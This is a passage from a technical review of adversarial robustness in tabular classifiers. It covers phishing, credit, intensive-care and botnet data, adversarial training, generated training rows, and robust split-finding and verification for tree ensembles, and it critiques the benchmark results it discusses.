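The phishing data is convenient for ranking the networks because half the addresses are legitimate. With equal classes, clean accuracy is the average of recall and the true-negative rate (the share of legitimate addresses the model lets through), so the true-negative rate is twice the accuracy minus the recall. For the adversarially trained STG, this is 2 × 86.2 − 94.3 = 78.1%.

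The average of the true-negative rate and robust recall is the accuracy a model would have if every phisher attacked and no legitimate site did. The paper does not report this number, which is calculated here from its figures.

| Network on URL, adversarial training | Robust recall | Legitimate addresses let through | Average | Average with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 90.0% | 78.1% | 84% | 74% |
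| VIME | 69.8% | 91.6% | 81% | 71% |
| TabTransformer | 56.7% | 92.1% | 74% | 52% |
| RLN | 56.2% | 91.3% | 74% | 53% |
| TabNet | 91.8% | 40.6% | 66% | 53% |

TabNet has the highest robust recall but the lowest average, because it blocks 59% of legitimate addresses. STG has the highest average. An STG with no defence matches the adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN, so on this data the choice of architecture matters about as much as the defence.

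The average assumes that every phishing address has been altered to fool the model, which is the worst case. In practice some phishers will not bother. If a share a of them attacks, accuracy is

clean accuracy − a · (clean recall − robust recall) / 2

If a is the share of phishers who attack, STG's overall accuracy in percent is 92.0 − 17.7a with standard training and 86.2 − 2.15a with adversarial training. The two are equal at a = 0.37, and below that point STG makes fewer mistakes with standard training. The equivalent point is about 3% for VIME, 4% for TabTransformer, 5% for RLN and 66% for TabNet, so three of the five networks gain from adversarial training even if only about one phisher in twenty attacks.

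STG's lead over VIME is also less certain in real traffic, where far fewer than half of addresses are phishing. STG catches 20 more of every 100 altered phishing addresses than VIME does, but it also wrongly blocks 13 or 14 more of every 100 legitimate ones. If one address in a hundred is phishing, STG is the better choice only when missing a phishing address does at least 66 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That may well be true for a bank but probably not for an ordinary web browser.

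### TabNet's collapse

Adversarial training ruins TabNet on three of the four datasets in the table and badly damages it on the fourth. Which class the model over-predicts varies by dataset. It approves every loan on LCLD, predicts death for almost every patient on WiDS, and flags only two of about 55,000 connections in the botnet data, one of them correctly. On URL, it still separates the classes to some degree but flags most legitimate addresses.

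Djilani and colleagues found the same behaviour on HELOC, another credit dataset, where the adversarially trained TabNet always predicts the positive class. It therefore scores 100% under every attack, and they warn readers to disregard that score.

The networks have not forgotten everything, however. Their AUC holds up much better than their predictions do:

| Data | AUC, standard training | AUC, adversarial training | MCC, adversarial training |
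|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.035 |
| URL | 0.986 | 0.947 | 0.495 |
| WiDS | 0.870 | 0.835 | 0.003 |
| LCLD | 0.722 | 0.656 | 0.000 |

The botnet detector still ranks nearly all malicious connections above nearly all harmless ones, but its scores have shifted so far that almost none cross the threshold. Choosing a new threshold on validation data would probably restore much of the clean performance, but nobody has reported how well the adjusted model would withstand CAA.

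The cause is unknown, but one possibility is batch normalisation, which TabNet uses throughout. During training, it rescales values inside the network using the mean and spread of the current batch. At test time, it uses averages stored during training. When half of each training batch has been attacked, these averages reflect a mix of clean and attacked rows, so they do not match clean test rows. This mismatch could shift all scores in the same direction while mostly preserving their order. However, the training attack changes each row very little, so the mismatch would have to grow a great deal through the layers to have this effect.

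The attack cannot fully explain TabNet's collapse, because several TabNets that Simonetto and colleagues trained on synthetic rows without an attack also collapsed. TabNet may be fragile when its training rows come from more than one source. Until someone finds the fault, its adversarially trained versions should not count as evidence about how attention or feature selection affects robustness.

### What later comparisons add

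Djilani and colleagues reran CAA on the same adversarially trained networks for URL, LCLD and WiDS. Their robust recall figures are within about four percentage points of the 2024 figures. This shows that the attack gives stable results, but not that newly trained networks would score the same.

Their paper does separate the gradient attack from the full one, and on the phishing data this exposes a problem.

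| Network on URL, adversarial training | Robust recall, CAPGD only | Robust recall, CAA |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 81.3% | 52.3% |
| TabTransformer | 81.0% | 52.9% |
| VIME | 78.8% | 67.8% |
| STG | 91.6% | 89.8% |
| TabNet | 93.8% | 91.8% |

With standard training, CAPGD alone cut RLN's accuracy to 11.5%, nearly as low as the 10.6% under the full attack. After training on PGD examples, RLN withstood the gradient attack most of the time, but the genetic search lowered its accuracy by another 29 points. Part of the robustness that RLN and TabTransformer gained on this dataset is therefore specific to gradient attacks. On LCLD and WiDS, the gap between CAPGD and the full attack is only about a point, so the problem is not general.

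HELOC, the more discouraging addition, covers homeowners with credit lines, and the task is to predict whether they will pay on time. After adversarial training, robust recall is 24.5% for RLN, 15.1% for STG, 10.2% for VIME and 2.4% for TabTransformer. TabTransformer, the weakest here, was the most robust network on LCLD, which is also credit data. Adversarial training also moves STG's threshold in the opposite direction on HELOC, where its clean recall rises from 43.4% with standard training to 88.8%, whereas on LCLD it fell by about 50 points. Djilani and colleagues do not give false-positive rates for these networks, so readers cannot tell how many of the extra detections are useful.

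The introduction to their paper could mislead readers who compare architectures, because it gives 81.5% on LCLD for an adversarially trained STG, while the results table gives 13.4%. The higher number is close to what TabularBench reports for an STG that was also trained on synthetic rows from CTGAN, so it probably belongs to that model.

#### Are transformers more robust?

*Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues that attention gives TabTransformer a built-in advantage, but none of its three pieces of evidence is strong.

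Its own experiment adds random noise to network traffic. The false-alarm rate stays between 1.5% and 2.9% for a TabTransformer trained with extra synthetic rows, but reaches 4.3% for a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network of fully connected layers) and 38.4% for another simple network. Random noise is a much easier test than an attack, because in a table with many columns, most random changes barely move the data in the few directions that would fool the model.

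The paper also cites He and colleagues, who reported that attacks in TabAttackBench needed larger budgets to succeed as often against the transformers as against an MLP or logistic regression. The benchmark includes FT-Transformer, a newer design that applies attention to both numerical and categorical features. This result is the most relevant of the three, but the attacks in TabAttackBench ignore relations between features, and on LCLD such attacks did not distinguish a robust network from a vulnerable one.

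In Djilani and colleagues' results, STG resists transferred attacks, while TabTransformer is among the easiest networks to fool with adversarial rows made against RLN. On LCLD, these rows leave TabTransformer with 14.1% accuracy and STG with 63.7%. On URL, the figures are 13.9% and 84.3%. These results contradict the paper's claim that rows made against other models transfer least to TabTransformer.

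That last result suggests that TabTransformer and RLN make similar mistakes, plausibly because TabTransformer is close to an ordinary MLP on the phishing data. Numerical features in TabTransformer skip the attention step and go straight to an MLP at the end. The phishing data is largely counts and lengths, so attention has few features to process.

It is unknown whether FT-Transformer does better under attacks that respect the constraints, because neither He and colleagues nor Djilani and colleagues ran CAA on an adversarially trained one. The newer models that Djilani and colleagues did test are the foundation models TabPFN and TabICL, which work on different principles.

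### Must robustness cost accuracy?

The losses in these tables could come from poor training or from the nature of the task. There are theoretical arguments for both, mostly from work on images.

#### The case for an unavoidable cost

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) constructs a task in which no model can be both accurate and robust. A version with round numbers has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and 101 features. The first feature equals the class in 95% of rows and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each of the other hundred averages +0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so any one of them alone predicts the class poorly.

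The average of the hundred weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.6, each weak feature's mean can shift from +0.3 to −0.3, and a classifier that relies on these features is then right 0.1% of the time. The same attack can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.4, which does not change its sign, so a model that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

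Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier in this setting faces a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. If the strong feature is right with probability p, any model with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ · p / (1 − p). With p = 0.95, a model that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

Zhang and colleagues base TRADES on the identity that a model's robust error is its clean error plus its boundary error, the share of rows that it classifies correctly but an attack can flip. Under attack, TabTransformer misses 92.1% of bad loans on LCLD. It misses 30.5% even without the attack, and the attack flips the other 61.6%. After adversarial training, it misses 26.1% without the attack, and the attack flips another 3.6%.

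They also give an extreme example in which a single feature's range is cut into narrow stripes that alternate between the two classes, each exactly as wide as the attacker's budget. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can push every row into a neighbouring stripe. A model that always gives the same answer has clean and robust errors of 50%, so minimising robust error leads to a constant model. The data did not force this outcome on TabNet, since the other four networks trained on the same rows without becoming constant.

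#### Whether the assumptions fit tables

The argument of Tsipras and colleagues holds only if an attacker can shift all the weakly predictive features at once, and far enough to reverse their correlation with the label. Domain constraints make the first condition harder to meet, since applicants can't change most of the features in LCLD.

The second depends on scaling. Moving a hundred features by 0.6 each is an L2 distance of 6, twelve times the TabularBench budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the hundred features, that budget would move each by only 0.05, and the classifier that averages them would still be right 99.4% of the time. But the features in the example have a standard deviation of 1, and a feature scaled from 0 to 1 usually varies much less. If the features shrink by a factor of ten and the budget stays at 0.5, the same classifier is right about 2% of the time. Whether the theorem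 matters in practice for a given table therefore depends largely on the standard deviations of its columns.

The baseline of Kireev and colleagues, which ignores every feature the attacker can change, is a more direct test. Its loss of accuracy is an upper limit on how much a robust model must lose, because a better model could still get some useful information from the changeable features. This limit was close to zero on their bot data but much higher for payment fraud and loan defaults.

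#### Replies to the theory

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, accept the mathematics but dispute that real data looks like this. In several image datasets, they found that the distance between examples of different classes was more than twice the usual attack budget. When classes are that far apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust, so they attribute the observed losses to training methods that fail to find it.

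The reply probably does not hold for LCLD. Even XGBoost reaches an AUC of only 0.723 there, so many nearly identical loans must have ended differently, and no model can separate them with a margin. The reply is more likely to hold for the phishing data, where XGBoost reaches 0.993. One could check by measuring the distance from each phishing address to the nearest legitimate one with the same values for the features a phisher cannot change. If few pairs are closer than 1.0, twice the budget, then STG's loss of almost six points of clean accuracy on that data is due to the training and is avoidable.

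Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, point to a shortage of data as the source of the tradeoff. They show that training on correctly labelled altered examples can raise error on clean data even when the best possible model is both accurate and robust, because the altered examples can pull the fit in the wrong direction when the sample is limited. In their setting the conflict disappears with enough data, and in practice they reduce it by adding unlabelled examples.

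This explanation also fits the phishing data better than the credit data. The credit dataset, LCLD, has plenty of training rows, while the phishing dataset, URL, has fewer than 8,600 for training and validation together. It is not easy to collect more URL rows with matching features, which is one reason to try generating them.

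## What synthetic training data adds

A defender who cannot collect more rows can train a generator on the existing ones and sample new rows from it. The generator learns only from the training set, so it is not obvious that its rows should help. The reasons for trying this approach come from research on images.

### Why robust learning may need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need far more examples than an ordinary one. In their setting, the rows of two classes scatter around two averages that are mirror images of each other. A single training row is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. If an attacker can move each of the d features by up to ε, the number of rows n needed for a robust classifier satisfies

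c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm. With 100 times as many features, robust learning therefore takes roughly ten times as many rows, while ordinary learning still takes one. The group saw a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their adversarially trained network was right on 47% of attacked test images, about 50 percentage points below its score on attacked training images.

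The proof may not apply to tabular data. It covers attackers who can move every feature by the same amount, and Schmidt and colleagues left the L2 distance, which TabularBench uses, to future work. They also found that the need for extra data can disappear when features are binary, because a model can round each altered value back to the nearest permitted one. In TabularBench, the perturbation budget is too small to change a binary feature.

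Later theoretical papers differ on how much extra data helps. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which does not, so unlabelled examples can supply much of the extra data needed. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that extra data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and standard models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that extra data can even make a robust model worse on clean data.

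The strongest practical result came from Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They trained a diffusion model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, sampled new images from it and had an ordinary classifier label them. The robust network then minimised

α · (loss on attacked real images) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked generated images)

Adding synthetic training data raised the best robust accuracy without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% that an earlier model reached with extra real images.

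Even poor generated images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to each class and drew a million very blurry images from it. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real. It rose by less at other shares between 50% and 90%, and fell when generated images outnumbered real ones. They concluded that new examples must be varied and complement the training set. They thought common ways of altering existing images had failed in adversarial training because the altered images stay close to the originals.

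### Six sources of rows

Simonetto and colleagues applied this idea to tabular data using five generators and one mixing rule. Three of the generators are GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network produces rows and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones.

| Source | How it makes a row |
|---|---|
| WGAN | a basic GAN with a more stable loss, not designed for tables |
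| TableGAN | a GAN with an added classifier that checks whether the label fits the other features |
| CTGAN | a GAN that produces rows for a requested category, and practises rare categories more often than they occur |
| TVAE | a variational autoencoder, which compresses rows into a short code and learns to rebuild rows from such codes |
| GOGGLE | a network that learns a graph of which features depend on which, and generates each feature from its neighbours |
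| CutMix | no generator: it takes two real rows of the same class and combines a random half of the features from one with the rest from the other |

The group generated 100 synthetic rows for every real one, or 1,143,000 for the phishing data. During training, they added one synthetic row for each real row in the batch, so real rows made up 50% of it, the lowest share that helped in the blurry-image experiment. The benchmark includes no other ratio and no diffusion model, the kind of generator that worked for Gowal and colleagues.

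### Making generators obey the rules

Generators often produce impossible rows. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tested the same five generators on six datasets, including the phishing, credit and intensive-care data. On one dataset, every row from WGAN broke at least one rule. On another, more than 95% of the rows from each generator did.

Their solution is a constraint layer at the end of the generator, which handles rules written as linear inequalities. It goes through the features in a fixed order and moves each one as little as possible:

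new value = min( max(generated value, lower bound), upper bound )

The bounds come from the rules and the features already set. Suppose the rules require an applicant to have at least one open credit account and no more open accounts than total accounts, and a generator proposes 0 total accounts and 3 open ones. If the layer accepted the total of 0, no number of open accounts would satisfy both rules. To prevent this, the method combines the rules before training to derive limits on the earlier features. In this example, the total must be at least 1, so the layer raises the total from 0 to 1 and then lowers the number of open accounts from 3 to 1.

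Gradients pass through the layer, so a generator can train with it in place. Stoian and colleagues report improvements of up to 6.5% in the rows' usefulness for training ordinary models and their similarity to the real data. Adding the layer only after training also guarantees valid rows and still gives some improvement.

Linear inequalities cannot express "the term is 36 or 60 months" or the if-then rules in the phishing data. In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) extended the layer to any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Each feature can then have several separate permitted ranges, and the layer moves a forbidden value to the nearest permitted one. A generated term of 45 months becomes 36, and one of 50 becomes 60. Without the layer, more than half of the rows broke a rule in 13 of the 25 combinations of generator and dataset.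 The layer eliminated all violations and improved the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of models trained on the rows by up to 21.4%.

Neither layer can handle LCLD's non-linear instalment formula. A defender could recompute the instalment after generation, as CAPGD's repair step does, or use CARDIFF, the diffusion method behind the newer attack on LCLD. Dogoulis and colleagues designed CARDIFF to refine the output of any existing model, and it accepts non-linear equations. It can fail when the starting row is too far from real data, and they tested it on attacks and power-grid calculations, not on training rows.

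It is unclear how much the validity of synthetic rows matters for robustness. Both papers by Stoian measure ordinary performance rather than robustness. Simonetto and colleagues offer synthetic data with and without constraint satisfaction, but their results do not compare the two. Validity may also matter little in their setup, because the training attack most likely ignores the constraints and can make a valid row invalid before the network trains on it. CutMix can also break relations between features, for example by combining the amount of one loan with the instalment of another.

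### Results on the credit data

The table below shows robust recall (%) after adversarial training on LCLD, with MCC under attack in brackets. The MCC values are calculated from the published results, as in the earlier sections. TabNet is omitted because it collapses with every source.

| Rows added | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.3 (0.20) | 63.0 (0.20) | 10.4 (−0.22) | 12.1 (0.10) |
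| WGAN | 62.8 (0.19) | 40.2 (0.04) | 53.0 (0.17) | 59.7 (0.22) |
| TableGAN | 56.4 (0.18) | 47.9 (0.08) | 53.7 (0.20) | 60.1 (0.22) |
| CTGAN | 78.5 (0.20) | 54.3 (0.07) | 76.8 (0.19) | 81.2 (0.19) |
| TVAE | 66.5 (0.22) | 64.3 (0.22) | 66.1 (0.22) | 67.8 (0.23) |
| GOGGLE | 60.5 (0.21) | 32.0 (−0.03) | 53.2 (0.21) | 68.2 (0.23) |
| CutMix | 71.0 (0.22) | 47.0 (0.15) | 52.9 (0.20) | 36.2 (0.22) |

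VIME gains the most from synthetic data. Adding TVAE's synthetic rows raises its robust recall from 10.4% to 66.1% and lowers its clean MCC only from 0.250 to 0.240. Synthetic data can also make a model less robust. Adding GOGGLE's rows cuts RLN's robust recall from 63.0% to 32.0% but slightly raises its clean MCC, to 0.247, so a lender who checked only clean scores would miss the drop.

The training data source hardly matters for TabTransformer. Robust recall ranges from 56.4% to 78.5%, but MCC under attack stays between 0.18 and 0.22, so most of the difference comes from how often each version flags a loan. TVAE is the safest choice on this dataset, with the highest or joint highest MCC under attack for all four networks.

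A shortage of data cannot easily explain these gains, because LCLD already has plenty of real rows and VIME improves with every source of synthetic rows, including CutMix, which only rearranges existing ones. The VIME model trained without synthetic rows may have been an unlucky run, but we cannot check this with only one trained network per combination.

### Results on the other datasets

If scarce data were the main problem, synthetic data should help most on the phishing dataset, which is by far the smallest of the four. The next table again shows robust recall after adversarial training. The figure in brackets is the average of robust recall and the share of legitimate addresses let through.

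| Rows added | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.7 (74) | 56.2 (74) | 69.8 (81) | 90.0 (84) | 91.8 (66) |
| WGAN | 56.9 (74) | 54.7 (73) | 65.0 (79) | 81.2 (83) | 89.6 (85) |
| TableGAN | 40.9 (67) | 55.5 (75) | 64.5 (79) | 80.9 (83) | 0.0 (50) |
| CTGAN | 66.0 (78) | 62.5 (77) | 66.9 (79) | 79.8 (82) | 89.9 (85) |
| TVAE | 61.2 (76) | 59.8 (76) | 63.6 (78) | 79.5 (81) | 87.2 (83) |
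| GOGGLE | 54.1 (73) | 66.1 (79) | 73.7 (81) | 85.6 (84) | 66.5 (77) |
| CutMix | 40.3 (67) | 60.8 (77) | 68.6 (80) | 42.7 (68) | 89.7 (84) |

The gains are modest for models other than TabNet. TabTransformer gains about nine points of robust recall with CTGAN but loses 16 with CutMix. RLN gains ten points with GOGGLE. VIME and STG do not gain on the combined score, and CutMix more than halves STG's robust recall.

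TabNet improves a great deal with synthetic rows from CTGAN or WGAN, though its robust recall does not show this. The share of legitimate addresses it blocks falls from 59% to about 20%, and it still catches almost 90% of the altered phishing addresses. This gives it the highest average in the table.

With TableGAN rows, TabNet hardly needs adversarial training. Its robust recall under standard training is 87.8% with those rows, compared with 11.0% on real rows alone, though its clean accuracy falls from 94.6% to 85.8%. The synthetic rows may blur the patterns in the text of an address and make TabNet rely on features a phisher has trouble changing, such as whether Google lists the page. Other networks gain far less from synthetic rows without adversarial training. On LCLD, RLN with standard training catches at most 0.5% of the altered bad loans, whichever source it uses.

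Simonetto and colleagues observe that on the phishing data, standard training with synthetic rows, for example from GOGGLE or CTGAN, can beat adversarial training without them. Within a single architecture, this holds only for TabNet with CTGAN or WGAN, and both of those models block about 60% or more of legitimate addresses.

On the botnet data, most networks already keep nearly all their recall under attack, so synthetic rows can help only a little. Some do serious harm. Adding CTGAN rows to adversarial training lowers RLN's precision from 90.4% to 32.7%. TabTransformer with CTGAN flags nearly every example as botnet traffic, and its clean accuracy is about 4%. The published results include no GOGGLE models for this dataset.

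### Is CTGAN best for clean performance?

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that CTGAN is the best source for clean performance on every dataset, with both kinds of training. But "performance" here again means recall on the critical class, which rises when a network flags more rows. On LCLD, STG with standard training shows the effect:

| STG on LCLD, standard training | Recall | Clean accuracy | Good customers rejected | MCC |
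|---|---|---|---|---|
| real rows only | 66.0% | 64.6% | 36% | 0.245 |
| with CTGAN rows | 84.1% | 50.3% | 58% | 0.215 |

The pattern holds beyond STG. For each of the four working networks on LCLD, with either kind of training, CTGAN gives the highest recall of the six sources but the lowest MCC, so it is the worst choice for a lender who wants a better classifier.

The likely cause of the collapses is the class mix of the synthetic rows. To find the cause, Simonetto and colleagues compared the rows that WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN produced for LCLD. The share of charge-offs differs by up to 29 percentage points between the three generators, with CTGAN at one end of the range. Only 20% of real loans end in a charge-off, so at least one generator must produce well over the real share. That generator is probably CTGAN, because its extra training on rare categories would raise the share of charge-offs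 if the label counts as a rare category. Anyone who uses synthetic rows should compare their class mix with the real one before training.

### Is CutMix best for robustness?

The benchmark paper also recommends CutMix for robust performance, saying that it is often the best source of synthetic data, in seven of 20 combinations of dataset and network. Seven would be fewer than half, and the count does not match the detailed results, in which CutMix never has the highest robust recall after adversarial training.

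On the intensive-care data, it lowers robust recall for all four working networks. MCC under attack, again calculated from the published figures, gives a better impression:

| WiDS, adversarial training | Robust recall | MCC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 65.1% → 50.8% | 0.30 → 0.33 |
| RLN | 66.6% → 59.9% | 0.30 → 0.33 |
| VIME | 52.1% → 43.5% | 0.25 → 0.30 |
| STG | 45.2% → 41.2% | 0.30 → 0.29 |

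With CutMix, the networks miss more dying patients but raise far fewer false alarms. For the first three networks, no other source gives a higher MCC under attack. A hospital might still reject CutMix, because missing a dying patient usually does more harm than a false alarm. CutMix does worst on the phishing data, where TabTransformer and STG lose much of their robustness. Gowal and colleagues would have expected roughly this from rows that add little to the originals, but the results on WiDS and LCLD do not fit that explanation.

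### Do clean scores predict robust ones?

On LCLD, clean and robust recall after adversarial training have a correlation of 0.76, so it seems a defender could choose a source of synthetic rows by its clean scores.

Much of that correlation comes from two models that flag very few loans, the STG trained without synthetic rows and the TabNet trained with TableGAN rows. A model that almost always gives the same answer has nearly the same recall before and after an attack, because small changes to the input rarely change its answer. The TabNet catches 11.6% of bad loans before the attack and 11.4% after it. The other 27 models in the calculation have much higher clean recall, so these two points pull the fitted line down at one end. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.56.

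The botnet data is more extreme. The reported correlation is 1, but nearly all the models catch about 95% or more of botnet connections, with or without an attack, while a few TabNets catch almost none. Any two tight clusters that far apart would give a correlation close to 1.

Even 0.56 is too weak to choose a model by. On LCLD, the adversarially trained RLN has a clean recall of 67.8% with GOGGLE rows and 67.0% with TVAE rows, with almost the same MCC. Under attack, one version catches 32.0% of bad loans and the other 64.3%.

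### The unexplained collapses

Training with synthetic rows often leaves TabNet little or no better than chance, even without adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues trained 46 TabNets with synthetic rows on the four datasets, and 30 have an MCC below 0.04. Only nine of the 184 models of the other architectures trained with synthetic rows score that low, seven with CTGAN and two with TVAE.

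The group looked for a cause in the WGAN rows for LCLD. They compared these rows with those from TableGAN and CTGAN, which they regarded as healthy because models trained on them did not fall to an MCC of exactly zero. They tried three approaches:

- They plotted the distributions of the labels and main features. TableGAN's looked closer to WGAN's than to CTGAN's.
- They ran statistical tests on the loan amount, term, interest rate, instalment, credit grade and label, and found no pattern specific to WGAN.
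- They trained a classifier to tell WGAN rows from TableGAN rows. It did no better than guessing, and neither did a detector for unusual inputs.

They concluded that no evident property of the WGAN rows explains the collapse. But comparing those rows with the healthy sources could hardly have revealed one, because TabNet fails with the healthy sources too. With standard training, it catches 4% of bad loans with CTGAN rows and under 2% with TableGAN rows. The other four networks train normally on the WGAN rows, with MCCs between 0.241 and 0.248. The collapse therefore seems to come from how TabNet responds to synthetic rows in general.

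The classifier was also too weak to settle the matter, because it scored 50% and missed a real difference. According to the group's own statistical tests, any two of the generators differ enough in the distribution of at least one feature that a simple cut-off on that feature would identify the source about 55% of the time.

CutMix builds each synthetic row from values in real rows of the same class, so each column keeps roughly its normal distribution within that class. TabNet with standard training still collapses with CutMix on three of the four datasets, so unusual values in single columns cannot be the general cause. The cause could still be broken relations between columns or the batch normalisation problem described earlier.

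Like the TabNets that collapsed without synthetic rows, many of these models still rank rows fairly well, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.70 on LCLD. The failures with CTGAN on the intensive-care data are worse. VIME has an AUC of 0.48 there with either kind of training, and the adversarially trained RLN has an AUC of 0.43. Both rank patients no better than chance, so changing the classification threshold would not fix them.

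## How tree ensembles are made robust and how they compare

Adversarial training as described so far relies on two properties of neural networks that tree ensembles lack. PGD needs a gradient, and a tree ensemble has no useful one because its output changes only in jumps. The "gradient" in gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost measures how the loss changes with the model's predictions, which doesn't help an attacker alter a row. Adversarial training also needs a model that can be updated repeatedly. A network's weights all change slightly after every batch, while a tree-growing algorithm chooses each split once and doesn't revise it.

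*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) tested adversarial boosting, the nearest equivalent to adversarial training for tree ensembles. Before adding each tree, the method alters every training row to fool the current ensemble, then fits the new tree to the original and altered rows together. The experiment used pictures of handwritten 2s and 6s, with 784 pixels as features, and allowed changes to up to 28 pixels per picture. Over 1,000 rounds, the ensemble trained on more than 11 million altered pictures. Its error on unaltered pictures was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary ensemble with shallower trees.

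The result was the hardest model in their comparison to fool by changing only a few pixels, but it was easier to fool than the ordinary ensemble under every distance that accounts for the size of the changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that this is because each round's attacks influence only later trees, so weak early trees remain in the finished ensemble. Their own method builds robustness into every split from the start.

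### Choosing splits by their worst case

Suppose six training rows have a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1. The class 0 rows are at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, and the class 1 rows are at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90. An attacker can move any value by up to ε = 0.08. A tree predicts class 0 below its threshold and class 1 above it.

| Threshold | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
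| 0.32 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary algorithm chooses a threshold of 0.50 because it separates the classes perfectly. But an attack can move the row at 0.45 up to 0.53 and the row at 0.55 down to 0.47, which misclassifies both. A robust algorithm chooses 0.32 instead. That threshold misclassifies the row at 0.45 even without an attack, but no row is close enough to cross it.

Real algorithms usually score how well a split separates the classes instead of counting errors. Chen and colleagues choose the split with the best score after an attacker has moved rows across the threshold to worsen that score as much as possible. Only rows within ε of the threshold can cross it, and only the feature in the split matters. This is why most robust tree methods use the L∞ distance, which limits the change to each feature separately.

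If k rows are close enough to a split's threshold to cross it, there are 2^k ways to place them, far too many to check for every candidate split. For trees that use information gain, a standard measure of separation, Chen and colleagues showed that the attacker's best strategy is to make the shares of the two classes that go left as equal as possible. With a split at 0.50, all of class 0 and none of class 1 go left, but the attacker can make the two middle rows swap sides, which changes the shares to two thirds and one third. With a split at 0.32, the shares are two thirds and zero whatever the attacker does, so 0.32 has the larger worst-case gap.

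For XGBoost, the method checks only four cases: no row crosses the split, all the nearby rows go left, all go right, or all swap sides. The split's score is the worst of the four. With two nearby rows, as in the example, these cases cover every possibility. With 20 nearby rows there are about a million possibilities, so the check is very rough.

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced GROOT, which efficiently computes the worst-case Gini impurity of a split. Gini impurity is zero when each side of the split contains only one class. In the example, an attack raises the impurity of the split at 0.50 from 0 to 0.44, while the impurity of the split at 0.32 stays at 0.25. GROOT also has a parameter ρ for cases where only some rows come from attackers. If attackers alter a share ρ of the six rows, the split at 0.50 makes 2ρ errors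 on average and the split at 0.32 always makes one, so the ordinary split at 0.50 makes fewer errors on average when less than half of the rows come from attackers.

#### Limits that differ between features

An attacker may be able to raise a feature but not lower it. In the example, the row at 0.45 could then reach 0.53 but the row at 0.55 could not move down, so a threshold of 0.54 would make no errors. If attackers change only class 1 rows, as in TabularBench, which focuses on the critical class, a threshold of 0.46 also makes no errors. Guarding against changes that no attacker can or would make lowers accuracy without any benefit.

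Several methods allow more precise limits on the attacker's changes. GROOT lets users set a separate range for each feature. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) extends the method of Chen and colleagues to ranges based on how hard each continuous feature is to change. TREANT, from 2020, accepts rules about what the attacker can do and works with many loss functions, but it runs an iterative solver for every split and is very slow. None of these limits can express an equation between features, such as LCLD's instalment formula.

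All of these algorithms are also greedy, meaning they choose the best split at each step without considering later splits. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead optimises the tree as a whole and uses GROOT and TREANT as baselines.

### Proving that no attack exists

Robust splits do not guarantee a robust ensemble, because an attacker can change several features at once and exploit many trees together. Checking whether a row is safe requires finding the worst total output the attacker can cause across all the trees.

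Suppose a row has a feature value of 0.50 and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0.42 and 0.58. Tree A outputs −1 below 0.45 and +2 otherwise. Tree B outputs −1 above 0.55 and +2 otherwise. The total is +4, and the prediction is correct whenever the total is positive. The attacker can make either tree's output negative but not both, because the value can't be below 0.45 and above 0.55 at once. The worst total is therefore +1, so the prediction stays correct.

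A quicker method adds up each tree's separate worst case. Here the sum is −2, so the method fails to prove that the row is safe. However, it never certifies a vulnerable row as safe, because letting the attacker choose a different change for each tree only makes the attacker stronger. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) trains boosted trees by minimising an upper bound of this general kind on the loss under attack.

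An exact answer is easy to compute for stumps, which are trees with a single split, like A and B. Each stump uses one feature, and under L∞ the attacker can set each feature independently, so adding up the worst total for each feature gives the correct answer, which is +1 here.

#### Exact verification

For deeper trees, Kantchelian and colleagues turned the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. All values between two neighbouring thresholds lead to the same prediction, so the program needs one yes-or-no variable per threshold and one variable per leaf (an end point of a tree). Its constraints require that:

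- the answers to the threshold questions are consistent, so a value below 0.45 is also below 0.55;
- each tree has exactly one active leaf, and that leaf matches the answers;
- the active leaves add up to the wrong prediction.

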